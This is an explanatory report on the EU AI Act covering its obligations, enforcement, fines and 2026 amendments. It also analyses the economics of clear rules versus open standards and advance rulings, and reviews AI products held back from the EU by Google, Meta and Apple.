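# Knowing in advance what the EU AI Act allows: pre-clearance, regulatory sandboxes and official guidance

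## What the AI Act requires, who enforces it and when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, most of which fall before August 2028. It covers firms that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use AI in their work. As in most EU product law, the main duties apply before a product is sold. The maker of a lift or a medical device must show that it meets the legal requirements before the first customer gets it, and the Act extends this approach to AI systems that could do serious harm. Lawyers use the term "ex-ante mechanism" for a procedure or text that lets a firm know before launch what the law requires. In ex-post enforcement, an authority investigates a product already on sale, orders changes and imposes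 fines.

Many duties in the AI Act depend on words such as "appropriate", and an authority may decide what such a word means for a particular product only when it examines that product, perhaps years after launch. A firm that wants to know earlier has to consult technical standards or official guidelines, get an outside assessment, or join a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme of testing under an authority's supervision. Some other fields of EU law also offer advance rulings, in which the authority decides in writing how the law applies to one applicant's plans.

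### Four groups of rules

The Act sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for, and it bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

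High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. AI can fall into this group in two ways. The first is by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs a check by an outside body. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Annex III.

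Transparency duties apply to a wider range of products. Providers of chatbots must let people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is one. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply.

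The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which other firms build products. Providers must document each model, give information about it to the firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a source of "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties under the Act.

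### Providers and deployers

A firm's obligations depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional activity. When an employer buys recruitment software, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system must do nearly all the work required before launch. It must run a risk management process, check its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must then complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. The deployer mainly has to follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs. But under Article 25, a customer who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

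A system's intended purpose matters throughout the Act, and the provider defines it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole amended law, contains the definition, under which the intended purpose follows from the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises its product in a brochure as a way to find the best candidates could therefore make it high-risk, even if the manual describes a more limited use.

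### Who enforces the Act, and with what fines

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. They can demand documents, test a system, and order its correction or withdrawal. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

In July 2026 the EU widened the Office's remit through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 75, reproduced from the Official Journal in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions to this rule include AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. The Office also has sole charge of AI systems that are, or are part of, the very large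 online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act.

This division can put near-identical products under different authorities. A developer that sells a tool for sorting job applications built on its own model answers to the AI Office, while a software company that licenses the same model to build the same tool answers to a national authority. Employers who use either tool answer to a national authority, because the Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

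Within its remit the Office can inspect premises, copy records, demand access to a system and impose fines. When a national authority refers a suspected breach to it, the Office has four months to announce whether it will act. A firm under investigation may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially or if the firm breaks its commitments or supplied wrong information. If the Office finds no grounds for declaring non-compliance, it closes the case by a decision. A firm can therefore obtain a formal decision about its own product only after the Office has opened an investigation on reasonable suspicion. In an early sign of activity, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

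Article 99 of the original law, available in plain text as AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets three ceilings for fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

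The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large firms and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. For breaching a duty on high-risk systems, a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion at most €60 million. Except for prohibited practices, the Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum under Article 101 of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

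### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Under the 2024 text, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amendment prevented that. The signed text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to the regulation's second recital, technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which made the burden on firms heavier than the legislators had expected.

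The amended articles and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) produce this calendar:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
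| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking of output by generators that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
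| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under Article 111, a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2030 in any case. Whether the Act covers older software that is updated every few weeks therefore depends largely on which changes count as significant.

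### Precise duties and open ones

The high-risk chapter is ex-ante law, requiring testing, documentation and conformity assessment before the sale. Some of its duties are precise enough for a firm to check by itself. A provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and its technical documentation for ten years. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before the deployer acts on it.

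Other duties are much less specific. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Training data must be "sufficiently representative" under Article 10, and Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", but the judge is not specified. The provider must first decide for itself whether its system meets these requirements. A national authority can then require it to demonstrate conformity, and may disagree. A provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

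The requirements are vague because Article 8 ties them to each system's purpose and to the state of the art, and a single accuracy threshold could hardly suit both exam marking and border control. Still, the firm has to deal with the uncertainty in the meantime. The prohibitions are also vague, and the stakes are higher. The ban on manipulative AI, for example, depends on whether a technique "appreciably" impairs a person's decision and is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

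### An example: software for job applications

Suppose a small firm sells employers software that extracts names, qualifications and work history from job applications, puts them in a searchable database and flags any missing certificate. Customers now want the software to rank applicants too. Would that make it high-risk?

Recruitment is on the Annex III list, which includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (Simmons & Simmons, *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk*, 2026). The existing product may still be exempt, because Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task" or meets one of three similar conditions. In draft examples for recruitment, the European Commission treats software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database as exempt, along with a tool that checks professional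 credentials against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Under the draft guidelines, flagging incomplete forms could also be a narrow procedural task.

Under the European Commission's draft, however, tools that score and rank applicants by how well they fit the job are high-risk, even if recruiters can override the result. Such a feature would probably also count as profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Presenting the feature as a separate module would not help much, because the Commission proposes to treat connected components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The ranking would draw on the extracted data, so the whole product would probably become high-risk.

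The answer is less clear for simpler ways of ordering applications. Sorting them by date of arrival evaluates nobody, but putting complete applications first can affect who is considered. A recruiter with four hundred files may stop reading after fifty, and an applicant with a missing certificate is then excluded without anyone having decided to exclude them. The draft gives some support both for treating this sorting as procedural and for not doing so. Under the draft, flagging an incomplete form can be procedural, while sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" is not.

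The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue this guidance, but it is still only a draft. The Commission published it in May and invited comments until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Meanwhile the firm has to decide whether to build the feature and when to launch it. If it releases the ranking before 2 December 2027 and then makes no major changes to its design, Article 111 keeps the product outside the high-risk rules, provided that it is not intended for public authorities. If it adds the ranking after that date, it may have to meet those rules in full from the first sale.

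Each way of getting an answer in advance can be tested with five questions, and the firm's position shows why they matter.

1. When does the answer come? Before the firm hires developers, it can still change the design cheaply. A week before launch, it can only ship or wait.
2. How specific is it? "Ranking applicants is high-risk" settles the plain case and leaves the firm guessing about complete files first.
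3. Whom does it bind? An assurance from one national authority is worth less if its counterpart in the next country, or a court, can ignore it.
4. How long does it last? The firm will update its software, and perhaps replace the model underneath, many times after it gets the answer.
5. Who else sees it? Publication lets competitors use the answer and lets job applicants challenge it, but it may also reveal a product before its launch.

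## The economics of specific rules, open standards and advance rulings

Legal economists distinguish rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, from standards, which an authority or a court fills in afterwards. In the AI Act, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is a rule, and the "appropriate level of accuracy" is a standard. The Act also uses technical standards, which are engineering documents, so calling general legal phrases like this one "open standards" helps avoid confusion.

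In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, two questions that lawyers tend to confuse. Only the timing separates a rule from an open standard, and either can be simple or detailed. A rule can have forty exceptions, and an authority applying an open standard can consider a single feature of a product. People often complain that rules are crude because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Many of these complaints are about short rules, which legislators could refine with more work.

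### How many firms make a rule worthwhile

A specific rule costs more to write than an open standard because the authority has to study the products, consult the industry and decide cases that may never come up. With an open standard the authority can postpone this work, but every firm then pays lawyers to predict the authority's view, and the authority has to work out an answer in each dispute. In Kaplow's analysis, the more often the same question arises, the stronger the argument for answering it once, in advance.

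The software firm that wants to put complete job applications ahead of incomplete ones needs to know whether this sorting is high-risk. Suppose a precise rule on which kinds of sorting are high-risk costs €2 million more to prepare than a general phrase, but saves each firm facing the question €5,000 in legal advice. The rule breaks even at 400 firms (400 × €5,000 = €2 million). With 4,000 firms it saves a net €18 million, and with 40 it loses €1.8 million.

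The rule is harder to justify if products change so fast that the authority must repeat the work every two years, because it then needs 400 firms in each two-year period. But the calculation leaves out the rule's effect on conduct, which counts in its favour. Kaplow pointed out that firms are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Some firms will guess rather than buy the €5,000 of advice, and a few of them will guess wrong.

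An advance ruling can be cheaper than a general rule when only a few firms need an answer. If each ruling costs the authority and the applicant €20,000 between them, rulings for ten firms cost €200,000, a tenth of the extra cost of the rule. The two cost the same at 100 firms. Publication changes the comparison again, because other firms can read a published ruling without applying for their own. No firm will pay €20,000 just to avoid a €5,000 legal bill, however. A firm applies because it has more than that at stake, and how much more depends on what it would do without an answer.

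### Why uncertainty can produce too much care or too little

One might expect a firm that is unsure of the law to play safe. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it may also do the opposite, even if it cares only about its average profit and has no particular dislike of risk. In a simplified form of their model, the firm chooses the level of care that minimises

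x + P(x)D

where x is spending on care, P(x) is the probability that an authority finds the firm in breach at that level of spending, and D is the penalty. (Calfee and Craswell measured carelessness instead of care and let the penalty vary with the harm, but the firm faces the same trade-off.) Another euro of care is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected penalty, P(x)D, by more than a euro. The firm's decision therefore depends on how quickly P falls as spending rises.

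Suppose that a company can spend €5 million, €10 million or €15 million on testing a high-risk system, and that €10 million is the right amount when everyone's interests are counted. The fine is €30 million, the most an authority could impose on a group with a turnover of €1 billion. The table gives the company's expected cost in millions of euros.

| Spending on testing | Clear requirement to spend 10 | Slight uncertainty | Great uncertainty |
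|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 100% × 30 = 35 | 5 + 100% × 30 = 35 | 5 + 60% × 30 = 23 |
| 10 | 10 + 0% × 30 = 10 | 10 + 50% × 30 = 25 | 10 + 50% × 30 = 25 |
| 15 | 15 + 0% × 30 = 15 | 15 + 0% × 30 = 15 | 15 + 40% × 30 = 27 |
| **Cheapest choice** | **10** | **15** | **5** |

In both uncertain cases, a company that spends €10 million has an even chance of a fine. When the uncertainty is small, spending another €5 million removes that risk and saves €15 million in expected fines. When the uncertainty is large, the same €5 million lowers the risk by only ten percentage points and saves €3 million in expected fines, so the company does better not to spend it.

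Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, proved a general version of this result for firms that must pay for accidents if a court finds them negligent. They assumed that firms are right on average about what the court will require. Firms then take too little care if the uncertainty is large enough and too much if it is small enough. Firms also take too little if extra care is very expensive or if they expect courts to be lenient. The paper's example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology, and its example of slight uncertainty is car accidents, with which courts have long experience.

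By this reasoning, too little care is the greater danger in the first years of a law on a new technology. Partial guidance may then lead companies to take too much care. In the table, moving from great to slight uncertainty raises the company's spending on testing from €5 million to €15 million, and only a clear requirement brings it to €10 million. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article that approaches legal uncertainty from the lawyer's side, reaches the compatible conclusion that lower uncertainty tends to lead firms to more compliant positions and larger private gains.

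How much care a firm takes also depends on the penalty for a near miss. Calfee and Craswell compared two ways of setting damages when a firm falls short of the standard. Under full damages, it pays for all the harm, including harm that would have occurred even with proper care. Under incremental damages, it pays only for the harm that its shortfall added. A firm that narrowly misses the standard then pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to take excessive care, though it may still take too little. Fines under the AI Act can work similarly, because the percentages in Article 99 are maximums and an authority can impose a small fine for a small breach. But an authority can also order a firm to withdraw its product, and the firm then loses all EU sales of it, even if the miss was narrow. The risk of withdrawal gives the firm a stronger reason to overspend on care or not to launch at all.

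Uncertainty costs the company money however it responds. In the table, its expected cost rises from €10 million under the clear requirement to €15 million under slight uncertainty and €23 million under great uncertainty. It would therefore prefer a clear duty to spend €14 million to a vague one that probably requires about €10 million. As uncertainty grows, the company can adjust its care a little, but this recovers only a small part of what it loses through the higher chance that the regulator will disapprove. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, gave a related explanation for why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague laws and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

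Whether legal uncertainty harms firms depends on how authorities choose their targets. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of the same research, reports that more uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement. Under other patterns of enforcement, more uncertainty can be harmless to firms or even help them.

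### Minimum rules combined with later liability

Economists long treated safety regulation and liability for harm as alternatives. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four considerations for choosing between them. Liability works better where firms know more than the authority about the risks of their products. It is also often cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must also examine harmless products. Regulation works better where firms could not pay for all the harm they might do, or where victims are unlikely to sue.

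Recruitment software has features that favour each. Its developer knows the ranking model far better than any authority does, which is an argument for liability. But a rejected applicant seldom learns why, and would struggle to prove that the software was at fault. A start-up with few assets also has little to lose from a large claim, since it can go bankrupt instead of paying. (The AI Act relies on fines more than on claims for damages. A fine affects the firm's choice of care in much the same way, but the money does not go to the victim.)

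Shavell (1984) argued for combining liability with regulation in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. In his formal model, the regulator lacks perfect information about individual firms, so it requires too much care from some and too little from others. Liability alone also falls short, because firms discount claims that may never be brought or that they could not pay in full. Combining the two generally works better than using either alone. The regulatory minimum raises care among firms that would otherwise take the least, and the threat of liability leads the most dangerous firms to exceed it.

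Kolstad and colleagues (1990) reached a similar conclusion from legal uncertainty, without assuming that victims fail to sue or that firms go bankrupt. Once a regulator sets a minimum, the firm knows that no court will accept less, so it raises its estimate of what a court will require and spends more on care. This helps if the firm would otherwise have taken too little care, but makes matters worse if uncertainty had already led it to take too much. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later added a mild assumption needed to complete the argument.

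In Shavell's model, where a minimum standard is useful, the regulator should normally set it below the ideal level of care, because the remaining threat of liability makes firms do more than the minimum. That holds only if a firm can meet the minimum and still be liable. If compliance gives complete protection, the firm has no legal reason to do more, and the regulator has to set the requirement at exactly the right level, which takes detailed knowledge of products that it does not have in the model. An advance answer is valuable to a firm because it protects against later penalties, but that protection also removes part of the firm's motive to look for risks that the regulator missed.

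### What an advance ruling is worth to a firm

In an advance ruling, the authority decides a firm's own case, not just the minimum required of everyone. Suppose a group with a turnover of €2 billion expects a new feature to earn €10 million, and its lawyers put the chance that the feature is unlawful at 20%. If it is unlawful, the group would be fined €60 million, the maximum for its size, but would keep the profit already made. Suppose also that a ruling is correct and binding, and costs €2 million, including the staff time to prepare the application.

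If the authority detects every breach, launching without asking loses €2 million on average (10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2). A firm with no way to ask would drop the feature, even though it has an 80% chance of being lawful. If the firm can ask, it launches only after a favourable answer and expects to earn €6 million after paying the €2 million cost of asking (0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6). Before that cost, being able to ask is worth €8 million.

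Now suppose the authority detects only one unlawful feature in four. The expected fine falls from €12 million to €3 million, and launching without asking earns €7 million.

| What the firm does | Every breach detected | One breach in four detected |
|---|---|---|
| Launches without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Asks first, launches only if lawful | 6 | 6 |
| Drops the feature | 0 | 0 |

*Expected profit in millions of euros.*

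The firm no longer asks for a ruling. It would be indifferent between asking and not asking if the authority detected one breach in three. If the authority detected fewer than one in six, the firm would profit from launching the feature even if it knew the feature was unlawful, so even a free ruling would be worth nothing to it.

Delay makes asking less profitable. If the firm loses half its sales while it waits for an answer, asking earns only 0.8 × 5 − 2 = €2 million. That is still better than dropping the feature if every breach is detected, but if only one in three is detected, the firm would now rather launch without asking and take the risk.

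Higher fines are the textbook answer to low detection. If authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be four times as large, which here means €240 million. Calfee and Craswell showed that this multiplier is right when the offender has only two options, such as launching or not launching. When firms decide how much care to take, multiplying full damages this way makes the penalty too large, and the best multiplier is sometimes below one. €240 million is also four times the legal maximum for this group. To make the firm ask for a ruling, authorities would have to detect more breaches or bring the cost of a ruling below €1 million.

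### Why US taxpayers seldom ask

The best evidence that firms reason in this way comes from tax. In the United States, a taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, for a ruling on how the law applies to a planned transaction, and can rely on the ruling if it carries out the transaction substantially as described. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) reports that the IRS issued 1,436 such rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981, although scholars had called them indispensable. Tax disputes were common in 2007, when taxpayers filed 30,869 cases in the courts and 79,479 appeals within the IRS.

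Cost only partly explains why the IRS issued relatively few rulings. The standard fee reached $10,000 by 2007, but rulings were relatively rare even when they were free, as they were until 1987. Many rulings took three to six months, though an IRS official would normally contact the applicant within 21 days and, where possible, indicate the likely answer.

Givati's main explanation is that taxpayers who request a ruling give up advantages they would have in the audit system. The IRS audited about 1% of individual and company tax returns, whereas anyone who asks for a ruling is certain to have the transaction examined. In some industries the IRS audited all of the largest companies, but an auditor can miss a doubtful item in a long return, and a request draws attention to it. Requests also go to specialists in the national office, who are less likely than local auditors to make a mistake in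 the taxpayer's favour. Because the IRS publishes its rulings, with the names removed, a generous answer to one taxpayer encourages others to claim the same treatment. This gives the IRS a reason to be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, which is not made public.

A taxpayer may gain bargaining power by carrying out a transaction without first asking for a ruling. Givati imagined a transaction that earns $100,000 before tax, on which the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. There is an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000 and the expected profit is $32,000. The taxpayer has another project that would earn $40,000 after tax. If it asks first and gets an unfavourable ruling, it switches to the other project and nobody goes to court. If it has already carried out the transaction, it can no longer switch, and it will appeal because $32,000 is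 more than the $20,000 left after the higher tax. A tax authority that fears a damaging precedent may then concede.

Advance rulings protect taxpayers from penalties, but Givati concluded that this protection is worth little where the law is ambiguous. A US taxpayer that takes a reasonable position and loses will usually pay the tax it would have owed anyway, without a penalty. There are exceptions, such as when a company splits off part of its business and wrongly assumes that the split is tax-free. Both the company and its shareholders can then face large tax bills. Private foundations and their managers also face special taxes on certain transactions. Taxpayers do ask for rulings in these cases, which supports the theory, and the IRS issued 123 such rulings in 2007.

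Output remains small, at hundreds of rulings a year according to *Winning by Losing* (2025). The paper notes that applicants learn well in advance whether the answer will be unfavourable and can withdraw at any time. Givati's figures show that they withdrew about 320 of 1,652 requests in an average year between 2002 and 2006. The published rulings therefore include many of the approvals but few of the refusals, which makes them a poor guide for outsiders to where the limits are.

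The balance could be different for AI. A defensible reading of the AI Act may reduce a fine, since Article 99 lists intention and negligence among the factors that authorities weigh, but it does not rule out a fine or prevent an order to withdraw the product. A chatbot or ranking tool on public sale is easier to notice than a line in a tax return, but its training data and internal tests are much less visible, and a request for a ruling would reveal them to the authority. If firms behave like Givati's taxpayers, most requests will come from firms for which a wrong guess would be disastrous, and the firms least likely to get caught will not ask for rulings.

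### The case for open standards and later judgment

The case for giving clear answers wherever they are affordable assumes that the answers are good. An authority that has to answer early is often poorly placed to get them right, because it has seen only a plan or a prototype. After a product has been on the market for two years, there are complaints, logs, independent tests and perhaps a comparison with competing products, and an open standard lets the authority use all this evidence when it decides. An open standard also lets developers, who know their products best, choose how to make them safe, and the law does not need to be amended to allow a method that nobody had thought of when it was written.

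Rules also go out of date, and in AI this happens quickly. Under Article 51 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider can check before training begins whether a model will exceed this threshold. But the threshold measures computing effort, so as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing, equally powerful models can fall below it. The authority can revise a threshold, but frequent revision reduces the certainty that justified having one. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (Muchmore, 2016) argues that a steady, moderate level of legal uncertainty is likely to be better than large swings between certainty and confusion.

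With a precise boundary, a firm also knows exactly how far it can go. Suppose a rule covers software that ranks job applicants by merit but exempts software that puts complete applications first. A developer could then let employers define a "complete" application as one that includes proof of five years' experience and a degree from a particular kind of university. The software would do much the same job as a merit ranking but fall outside the rule. An authority can disregard the label if it instead asks whether the output materially influences the decision about a candidate. If the rule-maker adds an exception to close this loophole, developers can look for another, and each exception brings the rule closer to the length and cost that made an open standard attractive in the first place.

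Defenders of rules can fairly answer some of these arguments. An authority that judges afterwards can also be wrong, and may blame a firm for a danger that looks obvious only in hindsight. The boundary remains vague, so honest firms may stay well away from it while bolder competitors do not. Kaplow's condition still applies too. If thousands of firms face the same simple question, such as how long to keep a log, regulators learn little by waiting to answer it, and a good deal could be lost in the meantime.

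Demands for certainty still deserve some suspicion. Muchmore argues that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains, and often disguise a dispute over distribution. A firm that asks for clear rules usually hopes they will favour it. Strict and lenient rules can be equally clear, and the choice between them mostly affects people who take no part in the discussion.

The firm's calculation leaves out those people. Suppose the feature that earns €10 million would, if unlawful, do €30 million of harm to job applicants before anyone stops it. The fine doesn't change the total for society, because the state receives what the firm pays. Launching without asking is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = €4 million to society on average, and asking first is worth €6 million. With one breach in four detected, the firm still prefers not to ask, because it expects a profit of €7 million if it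 doesn't. For any harm above €20 million, society would gain from a ruling that the firm doesn't want to request. Voluntary rulings alone cannot solve this problem, which is a reason to make some checks before launch compulsory.

Compensating victims afterwards may not be enough. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers harm that money can only partly repair, such as death or serious injury, when potential victims can also change their exposure to the risk. It finds that negligence liability alone then gives the wrong incentives, and that the best policy may combine liability with regulation before harm occurs. Also, a person who loses a career opportunity because of faulty software and never finds out gets no compensation.

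The same figures show the danger of a wrong ruling. Suppose the authority, working from the firm's description, overlooks half of the unlawful features, and that its approval protects the firm from fines. It now approves nine features in ten. The firm expects 0.9 × 10 − 2 = €7 million, €1 million more than with an authority that made no mistakes. For society the result is 9 − 0.1 × 30 − 2 = €4 million, no better than if the firm had not asked for a ruling. An authority can limit the damage by keeping the power to revoke its approval when new facts emerge, but every ground for revocation makes the ruling worth less to the firm.

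## AI products withheld from the EU and the dispute over why

Since 2023 Google, Meta and Apple have each held back an AI product or project in the EU and given EU law or regulators as the reason. Critics cite these cases as evidence that EU authorities judge products subjectively and give their answers too late. The four best-known cases arose under laws other than the AI Act. Two concerned the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, and two concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers.

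| Product or project | Law | Elsewhere | In the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | GDPR | US and UK in March 2023, about 180 countries in May | Launched 13 July 2023 |
| Meta's AI training on public posts | GDPR | Already under way in the US | Paused 14 June 2024, began 27 May 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | DMA | US in October 2024 | Launched April 2025 |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | DMA | September 2026, in English | Still unavailable in December 2026 |

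### Two delays under the GDPR

Google planned to launch Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in the EU in June 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because its European headquarters are in Dublin, objected that it had not yet received a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this written analysis of privacy risks before any high-risk use of personal data. Google postponed the launch by about a month, gave users more information and control, and released Bard in July. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. By the regulator's account, the delay came more from missing paperwork than from doubt about what the law meant.

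Meta can more plausibly say that regulators answered it late. In May 2024 it told European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public posts. It relied on "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that lets a firm use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June, twelve days before the planned start, Meta paused the training plan after the Irish regulator asked it to on behalf of other European regulators. Meta said it had kept the regulators informed since March. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, which it said would be second-rate without European data, and in July it announced that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU.

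In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of the music service Spotify complained in a joint statement that Meta had broken no law but had to wait because regulators could not agree on how to proceed. In September, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and dozens of other signatories published an open letter that called EU decisions on data fragmented and unpredictable. They asked for decisions that were quick, clear and consistent, and that also let firms train on European data. noyb had already argued in June that Meta could go ahead at any time if it asked users for their consent, and that it had simply chosen not to ask.

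In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in an opinion that legitimate interests can sometimes justify AI training. Meta launched a text-only version of its assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training its AI on 27 May. By then the Irish regulator had got Meta to provide clearer notices, an easier objection form and further safeguards. Four days before the training began, a court in Cologne rejected a German consumer organisation's emergency application to stop it.

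Meta ended up using the legal ground it had originally proposed, more than eleven months late, which supports the complaint about slow answers. But users got better protection than they would have had in June 2024, and if the regulator had waited until after the training to act, it would have been hard to remove their posts from the finished model.

### Apple Intelligence, 2024 to 2025

Apple's first dispute was over Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for tasks such as rewriting text and summarising messages. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not release them on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that runs an operating system to give other firms free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Apple argued that this could force it to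 weaken its products' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors.

By August 2024, Apple had decided to offer Apple Intelligence to Mac owners in the EU (Meyer, 2024, *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*). The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. The features launched in the US in October 2024 and reached EU iPhones in April 2025, after months of negotiation (The Next Web, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The April release also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait until then anyway to use the features in their own language.

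### Siri AI, 2026

Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on 8 June 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini models and can draw on a user's messages, emails, photos and what is on the screen. The same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple announced that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads that autumn, or on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Macs and the Vision Pro headset would get it because their systems fall outside the DMA's gatekeeper rules, as *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explained.

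Apple objected to the access it would have to give competing assistants. It said EU regulators wanted any assistant to be able to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Apple considered this too dangerous without extra protection, because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or photos. It proposed launching Siri AI first and gradually introducing a "Trusted System Agent", a layer of software between a competing assistant and the user's data, over 18 months. The Commission refused and, according to Apple, accepted none of the company's other proposals.

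Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and that other assistants would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. He added that the Commission could not grant an exemption, just as a police officer could not exempt a driver from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that competitors' access would depend on the user's consent, and argues that an exemption would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a new market.

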